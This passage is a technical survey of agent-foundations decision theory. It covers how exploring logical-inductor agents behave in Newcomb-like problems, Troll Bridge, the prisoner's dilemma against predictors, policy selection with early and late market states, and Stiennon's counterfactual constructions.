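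Philosophers have discussed this effect as the "tickle" defence of evidential decision theory. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes the idea that sophisticated decision makers can examine their own beliefs and desires, and so break the correlation between their actions and the state of the world. Evidential and causal decision theory would then recommend the same actions. Other philosophers have used models of deliberation to challenge the defence, but Huttegger argues that it works for some kinds of deliberation. In Garrabrant's game, q is a belief that the agent can look up, and once the agent knows q, its action carries no further information about the prediction.

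A high rate of correct predictions does not prevent the failure. When q is 0.01, the market in effect predicts that the agent will take the 10, and it is right on 99% of days. It is wrong on every day the agent takes the 5, so its 99% accuracy does not mean that an agent that takes the 5 was probably expected to.

### When the predictor does foresee it

The result reverses if the predictor knows when the agent will explore. In a second example, Garrabrant gives the predictor its own logical inductor, which is much more powerful than the agent's. If the rule is about to force the 5, the predictor expects the 5 and the agent receives 105. If the rule is about to force the 10, the predictor expects that too, and the agent receives only 10. The market learns that the 5 is better, and the agent comes to take it almost every day. (Garrabrant's post names the 10 at this point, apparently by mistake,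 since its reasoning leads to the 5.)

With these payoffs, the predictor needs to foresee only a small share of forced actions for the 5 to look better. Suppose it foresees a share c of them, expects the agent's normal action otherwise, and hides its forecast from the traders. If the agent normally takes the 10 and gets 10, a forced 5 pays an average of 5 + 100c. If the agent normally takes the 5 and gets 105, a forced 10 pays an average of 10 + 100(1 − c). In both cases, the 5 looks better when c is above 0.05. This threshold is the difference between the two bills divided by the reward for the prediction. In Newcomb's problem with the usual sums, it would be $1,000 divided by $1,000,000, or one forced action in a thousand.

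Bell and colleagues prove a more general result for reinforcement learners that estimate a value for each action. They call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the learner is following that policy. If the learner's estimates become accurate and it increasingly takes the action it rates highest, any policy it settles on must be strongly ratifiable. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability of each action but not which one the learner will take, and the only strongly ratifiable policy is to take both boxes.

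Exploration rules out taking only box B. A learner that stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes have the same expected reward. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, so the learner could take only box B forever. But it could also take the five forever in the original five-and-ten problem, even though the ten is worth more.

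Bell and colleagues add that in most versions of the problem, the predictor forecasts the action itself with some fixed accuracy and foresees any randomising by the agent. The reward then depends only on the action, so the problem is an ordinary one for a reinforcement learner. They consider their own version more realistic for AI systems, which can act pseudorandomly even if others know their source code.

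### The prisoner's dilemma against an imitator

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that this is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each player. Cooperating corresponds to taking only box B, and the other player's choice corresponds to whether the box contains the money.

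Garrabrant considers an exploring agent whose opponent has similar computing power and tries to imitate it. Suppose, for example, that each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the imitator cooperates with probability c, the agent's expected payoff is 2c from cooperating and 3c + (1 − c) = 2c + 1 from defecting.

| Imitator's chance of cooperating | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
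|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 2.98 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.02 |

If both start by cooperating, the imitator cannot foresee the agent's forced defections, so it usually cooperates on those rounds and the agent gets 3. The agent learns to defect. The imitator then observes more defections and predicts more of them, which lowers c. The agent sees the imitator cooperating less, but has no evidence that its choice on any given round affects whether the imitator cooperates. Its average payoff falls from about 2 to about 1.

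Oesterheld and colleagues note that regret learning and fictitious play, in which each player responds to how often the other has chosen each action, also necessarily end in defection. They prove that their own agents, in which hypotheses bid for control of each decision, can do better. For any outcome that gives each player more than they could guarantee alone, some pair of these agents comes arbitrarily close to it in the long run. Mutual cooperation is one such outcome, but so are many less favourable ones, so the theorem does not imply that a given pair will cooperate.

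These agents also learn to take only box B in Newcomb's problem. If an option pays at least some known amount whenever the agent takes it, the agent's long-run average is at least that amount. With a reliable predictor, taking only box B pays $1,000,000 every time, even when the agent is just testing it. The argument does not carry over to Garrabrant's game, because testing the 5 when the market does not predict it pays only about 6. The theorem guarantees only about 10 in that game, which is what the other bill always pays.

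### Agent Simulates Predictor

In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent faces Newcomb's problem but has much more computing time than the predictor. It can therefore run the predictor's program and learn what is in box B before it chooses. The predictor cannot run the agent's program in full, so it has to forecast the agent's choice with a method that takes less computation.

Suppose a predictor facing a logical-inductor agent checks the price that the sentence "the agent takes only box B on day n" had on a much earlier day m, and fills box B if that price is above one half. By day n, the agent can recalculate all the prices from day m, so it knows whether the box is full. If box B is full, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 and taking only box B brings $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both brings $1,000 and taking only box B brings nothing.

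Forced trials do not change this comparison, because the day-m market could not predict them. *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* describes how an agent with ε-exploration therefore takes both boxes. The day-m market can learn from earlier decisions that such agents take both boxes, so box B is empty and the agent receives $1,000. (The post's author has since said that it has major flaws, but the ones the author identifies are in its proposed solution.)

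The agent would do better if it had little enough computing power for the predictor to calculate its exploration trigger. The predictor would then fill box B before each forced trial of taking only that box, and the agent would learn to choose that box alone and receive $1,000,000. The guard in *Embedded Agency* would likewise learn not to steal if the interviewer could foresee the forced thefts. *Predictable Exploration* proposes basing exploration on the prices of an earlier market so that other agents can predict it.

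### Whether the agent is making a mistake

On the causal view, the agent in Garrabrant's game makes no mistake. Once q is 0.01, the 5 yields 6 and the 10 yields 11, and the market prices both correctly. *Newcomb University*, a philosophical dialogue, makes this argument with an electrical outlet that has predicted whether someone will touch it. If it predicted a touch, touching it gives a regular shock and not touching it gives a worse one. If it predicted no touch, touching it plays a pleasant melody and not touching it does nothing. The outlet's program can no longer change, so touching it is better either way. Lewis likewise considers defection rational in the prisoner's dilemma, but acknowledges that this is controversial. Bell and colleagues report that philosophers still disagree about whether rational decisions must be ratifiable.

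Garrabrant considers the result a failure because the agent misses the large reward. A causal decision theorist can reply that the agent which gets 104 a day also faces a better price, and that on any given day it too would gain 5 by switching. But an agent that could choose its own program before the market had learned anything about it would prefer one that reliably takes the 5. Garrabrant makes a similar point about a related problem, in which an agent would want to commit in advance to a choice it otherwise won't make. He thinks it is a bad sign for a decision theory if the agents using it would rather replace it. The causal argument applies to the agent's choice once q is set, but it does not answer this objection to the agent's design.

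Some evidence also suggests that better designs are possible. Bell and colleagues suggest that a learner could in principle avoid the problem by estimating the value of whole policies, since the reward depends on the policy. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small learner that judges each policy by its worst expected result under a set of hypotheses. They report that it chooses the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. It handles only problems with a single state and a finite number of outcomes, and it starts with a model of the type of environment it faces, so it has not solved the harder task of learning that a predictor responds to its policy.

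In the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy and Abram Demski debated whether Agent Simulates Predictor is a fair test. Kosoy distinguishes two kinds of weak predictor. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, an agent that cares enough about the future will learn that taking only box B for long enough causes the predictor to fill it. If the predictor only analyses the agent's source code, the agent will take both boxes, and Kosoy doubts that this counts against the agent. An extreme example of a weak predictor could be a single line of code that always defects, with a code comment claiming that it does so because it knows the agent will defect. No agent could change that predictor's behaviour by cooperating.

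Demski agrees that an agent should ignore a predictor that is weak enough, but he thinks there are intermediate cases. A predictor that is something like a logical inductor can follow the early part of the agent's reasoning even though it runs much more slowly than the agent. An agent that settled on box B early enough could then be predictable and find the box full, though it would lose this chance if it thought as long as possible before deciding.

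They also disagree about how far repetition helps. Demski considers an agent that discounts the future so steeply that an extra $1,000 now outweighs what it would gain from a full box next time. Kosoy replies that such an agent should take both boxes, because it prefers the immediate gain. Demski objects that if the predictor can forecast well on the first round, an agent disposed to take only box B would be richer from the start. He adds that if the agent knows which round is the last, it has no future reward to protect on that round and takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this, so the agent has no reason to take only box B on the round before, and by the same reasoning it can lose the gains from many earlier rounds.

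The basic logical-inductor agent is in this position on every round, because it considers only the current day's utility. In Garrabrant's game, taking the 5 repeatedly would raise q and bring in almost 100 more on each later day, but the agent ignores that gain when it compares the 5 with the 10.

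## Troll Bridge, a problem that punishes exploration

In Troll Bridge, an action is safe if the agent chooses it and disastrous if a rule forces the agent to take it. This is the reverse of Garrabrant's game, where an action looks good when forced but turns out badly when the agent takes it habitually. The results are Sam Eisenstat's, and Abram Demski presents them in *Troll Bridge*.

An agent wants to cross a river. Crossing by the bridge is worth +10, and going through the stream is worth 0. A troll under the bridge knows the agent's program and blows up the bridge, giving the agent −10, if and only if the agent crosses for a bad reason.

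What counts as a bad reason for crossing depends on the agent. An agent that acts on proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA) crosses for a bad reason if PA is inconsistent, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including that the bridge is safe. For an agent that uses probabilities, the bad reason is a rule that forces it to cross, such as exploration or the rule that it must take any action to which it assigns probability zero.

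The bridge holds if PA is consistent and the agent crosses because it expects +10, but Eisenstat's argument shows that the agent won't cross.

### Löb's theorem

The argument uses Löb's theorem, which also produced the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem. By this theorem, if PA proves that the existence of a PA proof of φ implies φ, then PA proves φ. PA can express this condition because one can encode proofs as numbers.

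The proof of the theorem is short:

1. Construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then φ". Gödel's methods for self-reference make this possible.
2. If S is provable, PA can check the proof, so it also proves that S is provable. Together with S, this gives a proof of φ. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if S is provable, then φ is provable".
3. By assumption, PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ". It therefore proves "if S is provable, then φ", which is equivalent to S.
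4. So S is provable. PA can verify this too, and φ follows.

If φ is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that a consistent PA cannot prove its own consistency. If PA proved that "0 = 1" is unprovable, it would also prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", and by the theorem it would then prove 0 = 1.

### Why the proof-based agent stays off the bridge

Demski's agent searches for the action with the highest provable payoff. Eisenstat's original example, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has a simpler program, which is enough here: cross if PA proves that crossing pays +10, and otherwise stay. Let D be the sentence "if the agent crosses, its payoff is −10". PA can reason as follows:

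1. Suppose that D is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays +10.
3. That proof and the proof of D give crossing two different payoffs, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
4. PA can also check that the agent's search succeeded, so it proves that the agent does cross.
5. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.

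So if D is provable, crossing leads to −10, which means D is true. By Löb's theorem, D is provable. If PA is consistent, it therefore has no proof that crossing leads to +10, so the agent stays.

Demski's write-up applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. A commenter pointed out that this is not valid in general. The argument above avoids the problem by discharging that assumption before applying the theorem.

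Another comment noted that the proof does not work for an agent that crosses by default when its search fails. Such an agent could cross without a proof that crossing yields +10, so step 2 would not hold. Demski's answer is to have the troll also blow up the bridge when the agent falls back on its default. He expects the proof to work again with this change, though he had not checked it in detail. He accepts that the troll has to be tailored to the decision theory under test, provided that the theory's supporters would agree that the reason for crossing is a bad one.

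Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have exploded if it had crossed. The agent reasons as if stepping onto the bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent. He does not object to the agent staying off the bridge, since crossing is safe only if PA is consistent, which the agent cannot prove.

Eisenstat calls the reasoning causally backwards because the successful proof search causes the agent to cross, but the argument infers something about the search from the crossing. He devised the example to challenge a conjecture by Garrabrant about what would happen if a false sentence φ were true. Roughly, the conjecture is that ψ would hold in that case if PA proves "if φ then ψ" and does not prove "if φ then not ψ". In the example, this implies that PA would be inconsistent if the agent crossed.

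### An agent that can weigh the risk

The probabilistic version makes the agent's refusal look more like a mistake. This agent gives probability 0 to anything PA can refute, and it follows three rules:

1. If the probability of crossing is 0, cross.
2. If the probability of staying is 0, stay.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional expectation, and stay if they are equal.

The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule. Suppose again that D is provable. The conditional expectation is then −10 for crossing and 0 for staying, so the third rule never makes the agent cross. If the agent crosses, the first rule must have applied, and the bridge explodes. D therefore follows from its own provability, so it is again provable by Löb's theorem.

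If p is the probability of an explosion, the expected value of crossing is 10(1 − p) − 10p. This is positive whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 it is 9.8. But the proof makes the agent certain of an explosion given that it crosses, whatever it thought of the risk beforehand. Demski notes that the agent would still refuse to cross if the penalty for an explosion were only 0.000001. *Pitfalls with Proofs* (2022), an introduction to the problem, combines this penalty with a prior chance of explosion of one in a million, and the agent still refuses.

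### Whether the proof needs unlimited reasoning

One objection is that no real agent knows every consequence of its axioms, so an agent that is 99% sure the bridge is safe might cross before it finds the proof of D. Demski replies that the agent only has to respect the proofs it finds, and that it will eventually find this one. The proof then raises its probability for D to 1, however uncertain it was before.

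One commenter objected that if "provable" means provable in PA, a limited agent might cross because it has not seen the proof, so step one of the argument no longer describes its behavior. If "provable" instead means that the agent's own search can find a proof, the argument describes the agent correctly, but Löb's theorem is about PA and might not apply to a limited search. Demski agreed that the second reading is right. He pointed to Critch's version of the theorem for bounded searches, but acknowledged that it needs extra assumptions because a limited search may miss the relevant proof.

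Eisenstat's example also has a bounded form, in which the agent searches only for proofs up to length n. The length of the proof that the risky action yields 0 grows in proportion to log n. PA can also prove that the action yields 10, by simulating the agent and showing that it does something else, but any such proof is longer than n. Searching longer therefore doesn't help this agent find the favourable proof first.

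### Whether the refusal is a mistake

Another commenter thought the proof-based agent was reasoning sensibly. If it crossed, it would have proved that crossing was a good idea, and hence that PA was consistent. PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, so the bridge would explode. Demski found this argument hard to dismiss for the proof-based agent, which never takes a risk without a proof. He reports that some supporters of proof-based decision theory think it perfectly reasonable for the agent to treat its action as controlling whether PA is consistent.

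He compares the suspicious part of the reasoning to that of a chess player who sees that she can force checkmate in four moves by putting her queen in danger. She decides against it because only poor players endanger their queens, and a poor player would bungle the next three moves. Demski eventually conceded that a move can be evidence about how well someone will play later. A player who has independent reasons to think she makes a certain move only on bad days should take them into account. The mistake is to call the move bad because she would play badly afterwards, when her only reason to expect bad play is that the move is bad.

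The probabilistic agent seems to make this mistake. It has no independent reason to think crossing is foolish, and it could have accepted a small risk. Another commenter suggested that D is the right conditional for an observer who knows the agent's program and sees it start to cross, but the wrong one for the agent to use when deciding.

Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion", after a standard objection to evidential decision theory. In the smoking-lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself does no harm. Someone who enjoys smoking has no reason to abstain, but smoking is evidence of the lesion, so evidential decision theory seems to recommend abstaining. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency in the agent's logic plays the role of the lesion, since it would cause both the crossing and the explosion. The agent therefore treats crossing as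 evidence that its logic is inconsistent.

Defenders of evidential decision theory can answer the original smoking lesion problem with the tickle defence, since the smoker can already feel the urge that the lesion produces. Demski has defended the theory against such cases but says his defences fail for Troll Bridge. One difference is that a consistent agent cannot establish its own consistency, so it has nothing like the smoker's urge to examine.

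### What forced crossings teach the market

Demski regards random exploration as a close relative of the chicken rule, with the zero-probability rule and the self-predicting agent's threshold as steps between them. A troll that punishes crossings forced by the chicken rule should therefore punish random ones too. If so, exploration does not solve the problem, even though the agent would sometimes cross and could see whether the bridge held.

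*Musings on Exploration* describes the version of Troll Bridge for logical inductors. The agent gets 1 for crossing safely, 0.5 for staying, and 0 if the bridge explodes. The troll blows up the bridge exactly when the exploration step makes the agent cross. Suppose the agent faces a new bridge every day, and exploration forces it to cross on 1% of days and to stay on another 1%.

| What the agent normally does | Average payoff when it crosses | Payoff when it stays | Average per day |
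|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | about 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.985 |
| Stay | 0 | 0.5 | 0.495 |

Whether the agent normally crosses or normally stays, the market's data support its habit. An agent that normally stays crosses only when forced, and each forced crossing ends in an explosion. The market learns to predict a payoff of 0 for crossing, which is accurate for every crossing so far. In the five-and-ten problem, the wealthy trader lost money on forced trials, but here a trader who bets against crossing makes money on them. Refusing to cross is reasonable given this evidence, but the agent gets about half the payoff it would get if it normally crossed. Keeping separate records of unforced crossings would not help, because this agent never makes any.

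A reinforcement learner that does no logical reasoning can get stuck in the same way. But one that starts out optimistic will keep crossing, because the crossings it chooses succeed. Demski therefore does not count this as a true case of Troll Bridge. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he requires that the agent refuse to cross whatever its initial beliefs, even though it would succeed if it crossed. A troll could make every learner fail by also punishing anyone without a record of safe crossings, but then no agent could build up such a record, so the failure would not be the agent's fault.

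Demski claims that a logical-inductor agent meets both conditions. It might cross successfully for a long time, then find the proof of D and stop. It would then be in the second row of the table, and its forced crossings would keep confirming the proof. He omits the derivation for this case, which is more complicated because the inductor's prices need not match a proof as soon as it appears.

### How a proof can take over the market

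Paul Christiano had doubted this version of the argument in a comment on Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). He suggested checking what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial wealth traded to make the agent cross. Demski replied that if a sentence's price jumps to 1 when it is proved, a proof that crossing is bad would immediately end this trader's influence. He thought the standard inductor would probably behave similarly but had not checked.

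*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) finds a loophole in the standard construction. The market scales down any trade that could lose more than the trader's budget under some assignment of true and false that agrees with the proved sentences. Once D is proved, a contract that pays if the bridge explodes, conditional on crossing, can no longer lose, because it wins if the agent crosses and is void if the agent stays. The market therefore does not limit how many of these contracts a trader can buy.

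A trader could therefore wait for the proof and then place the largest order it can write down. The largest number it can write down grows double-exponentially with the number of days, so this order would overwhelm even a trader with 90% of the wealth. The price would move to match the proof, and the agent would stay unless forced to cross. So a proof of D would make D true, as Löb's theorem requires. The post concludes only that the standard inductor can apparently fail this way, and that a version whose prices jump to 1 probably fails.

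The loophole also affects Garrabrant's wealthy trader. In the five-and-ten problem, "if Aₙ = 10 then Uₙ = 1" has a short proof, so another trader could buy contracts on the ten without limit and correct the false price. According to the post, this invalidates the argument that different logical inductors may settle on different bills. Its author suspects that the order in which proofs appear could lead any inductor to either bill. The loophole would not help in Eisenstat's harder case, where the ten is genuine only if a long computation returns an even number, because on the day of the choice there is no theorem about the ten for anyone to buy.

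### Limiting how far a proof can move prices

The post's remedy is to cap the number of shares a trader can trade in a day, based on how much wealth the trader is sure to have. The cap applies even when a trade cannot lose money. A proof of D would then no longer guarantee that the market believes D. The argument depends on the step "if D is provable, then D", which fails if a rich enough trader can keep the agent crossing despite the proof.

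The post adds such a trader, called the enforcer. It stays inactive until the market's estimate for staying is reliably below 0.505. It then buys contracts on a safe crossing whenever they cost less than 51 cents, and commits all its money before the price falls below 50.5 cents. As long as the enforcer has enough money, the agent expects at least 0.505 from crossing, so it crosses every day unless the trigger makes it stay.

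With the trigger described above, the enforcer's contracts are worth about 99 cents on average, so traders who sell them at 51 cents lose an average of about 48 cents per contract. The enforcer should therefore get richer at its opponents' expense, without depending on cancelled bets as the wealthy trader in the five-and-ten problem does. The cap stops opponents from overwhelming the enforcer with a single huge order before the bets settle.

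The modified market is not strictly a logical inductor. Suppose the price of a proved sentence is 1 − 1/n² on day n. A trader who buys one share a day earns less than $1.65 in total, but one who buys n² shares on day n earns a dollar every day without risk. The cap prevents traders inside the market from placing orders large enough to close the gap between the price and $1, so an outside trader can exploit it. The market protects only against traders who keep their orders within a fixed amount of their minimum possible wealth. According to the post, this is enough to recover every theorem in the original paper, because the traders in those proofs already respect the limit or would after small changes.

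The proof that the agent keeps crossing is also incomplete. It assumes that a gambler who plays a losing game against a much richer opponent will very probably never catch up. The author is confident of this but did not prove the version needed here. The proof also requires that news of explosions not arrive systematically earlier than news of safe crossings. Otherwise, the enforcer could lose its money before its winning bets settle. Observing each day's result before the next decision would avoid this problem.

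The market's designer must also know in advance which action to enforce, because the cap would equally protect a trader that pushes the agent to take the five. The theorem about the ten could no longer correct that trader's false price. The trader would still lose money if the agent explored, but an agent that doesn't explore could keep taking the five.

Demski objects that looser logic is an unprincipled way to pass Troll Bridge. By the usual standards for beliefs, a market should not price a proved sentence below 1, because traders could then make a guaranteed profit. Correcting the price improves the market's beliefs but makes the agent's decisions much worse. Demski wants an agent that crosses even though it gives every proved sentence probability 1. He would block the argument by letting the agent's counterfactual expectation for crossing stay high after a proof of D. *Passing Troll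 Bridge* also calls the modified market a hack and predicts that the true solution will drop exploration steps entirely.

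## Exploring early so that others can predict it

If others can't predict when an agent will explore, the agent learns only what happens when nobody expects its action. *Predictable Exploration* (October 2017) proposes letting others foresee the forced action, so that the agent learns what happens when they can rely on it.

The proposal has two difficulties. First, the agent's own market may also predict the forced action. Its price for every other action then goes to zero, and the expectations conditional on those actions are as unreliable as they were without exploration.

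The second difficulty comes from other players. In the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent who foresees that the agent will be forced to cooperate does best to defect. With the payoffs used earlier, the agent then gets 0, compared with 1 when both defect. It therefore learns to defect, although each player would get 2 if both cooperated.

### An early state chooses and a late state acts

The agent avoids the first difficulty if it makes its estimates before its market can predict the trigger. A logical inductor's state on each day is that day's prices, and anyone with enough computing time can recalculate the early states. The prices in an early state can therefore leave the trigger uncertain even though other agents can work it out by computing for longer.

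Deciding with an early state alone would make the agent predictable but also ignorant. The post's answer is to use two states. The early one chooses a policy, here a rule for turning the late state's prices into an action, and the agent then computes the late state and applies the rule. Demski worked this out two months later in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. For the decision on day n, the early state is that of day m = f(n), where f(n) is much smaller than n, such as log n. The agent follows these steps:

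1. Compute the early state's prices.
2. If the exploration trigger applies, pick a policy at random from a list.
3. Otherwise, pick the policy p with the highest value of Eₘ(U(x) | f(x) = m and the agent uses p on day x).
4. Compute the prices for day n and do what the policy prescribes.

The third step uses an unspecified day x because n may be too large for the early state to have sensible beliefs about it. For example, if f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n rounded down, m is 10 for every day from 1,024 to 2,047, and the early state estimates what a policy would earn on some day in that range. The policy itself can look up prices for sentences about the actual n.

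The trigger works like the self-predicting agent's but uses the early state's prices, so the agent still learns to take the ten in the five-and-ten problem.

The list of policies must grow so that it eventually includes the best one, but not too fast. If the list holds a thousand policies that are all worth 0.5, and the market's estimates are off by up to 0.1, the highest estimate will probably be almost 0.6. Demski's remedy relies on traders who bet that all the policies near the top are overpriced. They can correct the error if the list grows slowly enough, though he does not work out the exact rate.

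In Agent Simulates Predictor, suppose n is 1,000,000, the predictor can run the inductor only up to day g(n) = 1,000, and the early state is the inductor's state on day 19. The predictor can then recalculate the early state, its trigger and the policy it picks. If exploration forces the policy of taking only box B, the predictor fills the box and the agent gets $1,000,000. If exploration forces the policy of taking both boxes, the predictor leaves box B empty and the agent gets $1,000. The early state therefore learns to choose the policy of taking only box B. By day 1,000,000 the agent can calculate that box B is full, but it still follows that policy and leaves the other box.

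The result holds only if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n). If the agent chose its policy on day 5,000, this predictor could not recalculate the choice, and the agent would again learn to take both boxes.

The best policy also depends on how the predictor uses its forecast. If it fills box B whenever it predicts at least a 95% chance that the agent will take only that box, the best policy is to take only box B slightly more than 95% of the time and both boxes otherwise. This earns about $1,000,050 on average. If the predictor instead puts in an amount proportional to that chance, the best policy is to take only box B every time.

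Agents that search for proofs cannot easily copy this, according to a comment on *Predictable Exploration*. Such an agent would have to stop thinking early enough for the predictor to prove what it will do, but late enough to have checked that the predictor's proofs are sound. The commenter considers it very unlikely that any proof length meets both conditions, because of the bounded form of Löb's theorem. A logical inductor can learn from experience to trust a stronger reasoner without proving it sound, so it quite likely has a suitable period in which to choose.

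### NicerBot

Choosing policies also addresses the second difficulty, since a policy can make the agent's cooperation depend on the other player's. In *Predictable Exploration*, the main example is NicerBot, which estimates the probability that its opponent will cooperate and then cooperates with a probability ε higher. (This ε is part of the policy and separate from the exploration rate.)

The table uses the earlier payoffs and an ε of 0.01, and assumes that NicerBot's estimate is correct.

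| Opponent's chance of cooperating | NicerBot's chance | Opponent's average payoff | NicerBot's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 2.01 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

An opponent who understands NicerBot's policy cooperates 99% of the time. So when exploration picks NicerBot and the opponent can see this, the trial goes well, and the agent begins to choose NicerBot on other days. The small amount that NicerBot adds to its opponent's probability of cooperating matters most when two NicerBots meet. If each only copied the other's probability, they could stay at any shared level, including constant defection. With the addition, each tries to cooperate with a higher probability than the other until both always cooperate.

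NicerBot loses little against a player who always defects, since it gets 0.99 instead of 1. But it fails to get two kinds of opponent to cooperate. One is the basic logical-inductor agent, in either its evidential or causal form, which defects against NicerBot for the same reason it defects against an imitator.

The other is an opponent sophisticated enough to influence what the agent learns. It can defect whenever exploration picks NicerBot and cooperate only with more generous policies. For example, a policy might cooperate with a probability 0.4 higher than the opponent's. The opponent then does best to cooperate 60% of the time, which gives it 2.4 and the agent 1.2. The agent learns to be generous because the generous policy brings it 1.2, while NicerBot brings 0.99 and constant defection brings 1. The opponent then earns more than the 2.01 it could get from NicerBot. It loses some utility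 on the days when it punishes NicerBot, but a player who cares about later rounds may accept that.

Demski thinks two agents that choose policies this way could plausibly both become NicerBots, but he does not claim to have shown it. Two NicerBots are not in equilibrium, because each would gain by cooperating slightly less often, so he expects play to fluctuate around that point. He adds that the game could change dramatically if the two agents used different functions f.

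Sometimes the agent should be hard to predict. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If the opponent foresaw each forced trial of a single action, the agent would learn only that heads loses and tails loses. A policy of randomising wins half the time, even if the opponent knows the agent is using it. One commenter therefore suggested that an agent should choose its policy predictably and let the policy determine whether others can predict its actions.

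### Choosing before the facts are in

Some problems require the agent to decide how it would act in a situation that may never arise. The standard example is counterfactual mugging. *Timeline of decision theory* says Vladimir Nesov introduced it in March 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. Once the agent knows the coin landed tails, paying only loses it money, so an agent that compares single actions refuses. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. An agent that chooses policies by their value before the toss is called updateless. If a hard calculation, such as a distant digit of π, replaces the coin, an early state of the agent that cannot yet compute the digit will learn to choose the policy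 of paying.

The same method can also lead an agent to refuse. In XOR blackmail, a house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost $10,000. A predictor sends the owner a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner will respond by paying $100. After receiving the letter, an evidential agent sees that paying would mean there are no termites, so it pays. *UDT1.01*, a 2024 series of posts on updateless decision theory, compares the policies before any letter arrives. Paying costs $199 on average, because the owner receives the letter and pays 99% of the time and still has termites the other 1%. Refusing costs $100 on average. Demski shows that choosing from an early state gives the same result, since neither policy changes the probability of termites.

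### Combining early ignorance with later knowledge

In 2018, Nisan Stiennon tried a different combination in *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy*. His agent still compares actions with its late state, but it borrows an early estimate for any action that the late state considers very unlikely. It decides whether to explore on an early day k, and for an unlikely action a it replaces Eₙ(U | A = a) with

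Eₖ(U | A = a and the agent explores).

This number is well defined because on day k the market cannot predict which action exploration would force. The predictor can determine that action by the time it makes its forecast, so the estimate for taking both boxes is only $1,000. The agent therefore takes only box B in Agent Simulates Predictor.

The early estimate lacks everything the market learned after day k. Stiennon illustrates the loss by adding a $1,000,000 bonus for taking both boxes when a mathematical coin lands heads. The agent can work out how the coin lands, but the predictor can't do so in time. In this version, the predictor fills box B with $1,000,000 times its probability that the agent takes only box B. The agent should take both boxes on heads and only box B on tails. The predictor can't tell which of these an agent following that policy will do, so box B always holds $500,000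 when the agent is not exploring.

The table gives the estimates of an agent that follows this rule. The estimate for the action the agent takes comes from the late state, and the estimate for the other action comes from early exploration.

| Coin | Only box B | Both boxes, early estimate ignores the coin | Both boxes, early estimate uses the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | $500,000 | $501,000 | $1,000 |
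| Heads | $1,000,000 | $1,501,000 | $1,501,000 |

On tails, taking both boxes should look bad, because the predictor would have foreseen a forced choice of both and left box B empty. But the early estimate includes a 50% chance of the bonus, which makes taking both boxes look $1,000 better than taking box B alone, so the agent would take both on tails, contrary to the rule. The estimates support the rule only if the agent applies its later knowledge of the coin to the early trials.

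Applying later knowledge is safe here because the coin reveals nothing about the forced action. Other facts might reveal it, and conditioning on them would bring back the division by zero. Stiennon therefore looks for a quantity Y that carries as much of the late state's knowledge as possible but is independent of the action in the early state's view. This resembles the aim of differential privacy, the study of how to publish useful statistics without exposing any individual's data. The agent then averages the early estimates, using the late state's probabilities for Y:

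Pₙ(B | A = a) = the sum over all values y of Pₖ(B | A = a and Y = y) × Pₙ(Y = y).

The post claims a theorem for problems whose payoffs depend on the agent's action and on predictors of limited strength. Roughly, with some logical inductor, the agent does at least as well in the long run as any agent that always takes the same action. Stiennon later said in a comment that this does not quite work. His construction maximises the information Y gives about the late state's knowledge once the action is known, but the theorem and the examples need Y to be informative when the action is not known.

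The coin example shows why this matters. Let Y record whether the coin and the action "match", where heads matches taking both boxes and tails matches taking box B alone. If the coin and the forced action are independent and each is equally likely to go either way, Y gives no information about the action. Once the action is known, Y determines the coin, so Y gets the highest possible score on Stiennon's original measure. But if the agent holds Y at "match" while comparing its options, the comparison is useless, because the agent considers taking both boxes in a world where the coin landed heads and taking box B alone in a world where it landed tails.

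Stiennon also conceded that much depends on which facts the designer feeds into the construction, and that including many of them is not enough. The designer must also supply the day k. Even a repaired theorem would only show that a suitable inductor exists, because the proof adds a trader with a large budget that backs the best action.

### A test environment

Later that year, Stiennon described a simpler setting for the same problem in *An environment for studying counterfactuals* (2018). It replaces the logical inductor with ordinary probabilities, and a single observation represents everything the market learns between the early and late states. A decision problem has seven variables:

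| Variable | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The action, from a finite set |
| E | Whether exploration takes place, and which action it forces |
| O | What the agent observes |
| U | The utility |
| P | The prior, a joint distribution over the variables above |
| R | Random bits that the agent may use |
| C | The agent's output, which gives a probability distribution over U for each action |

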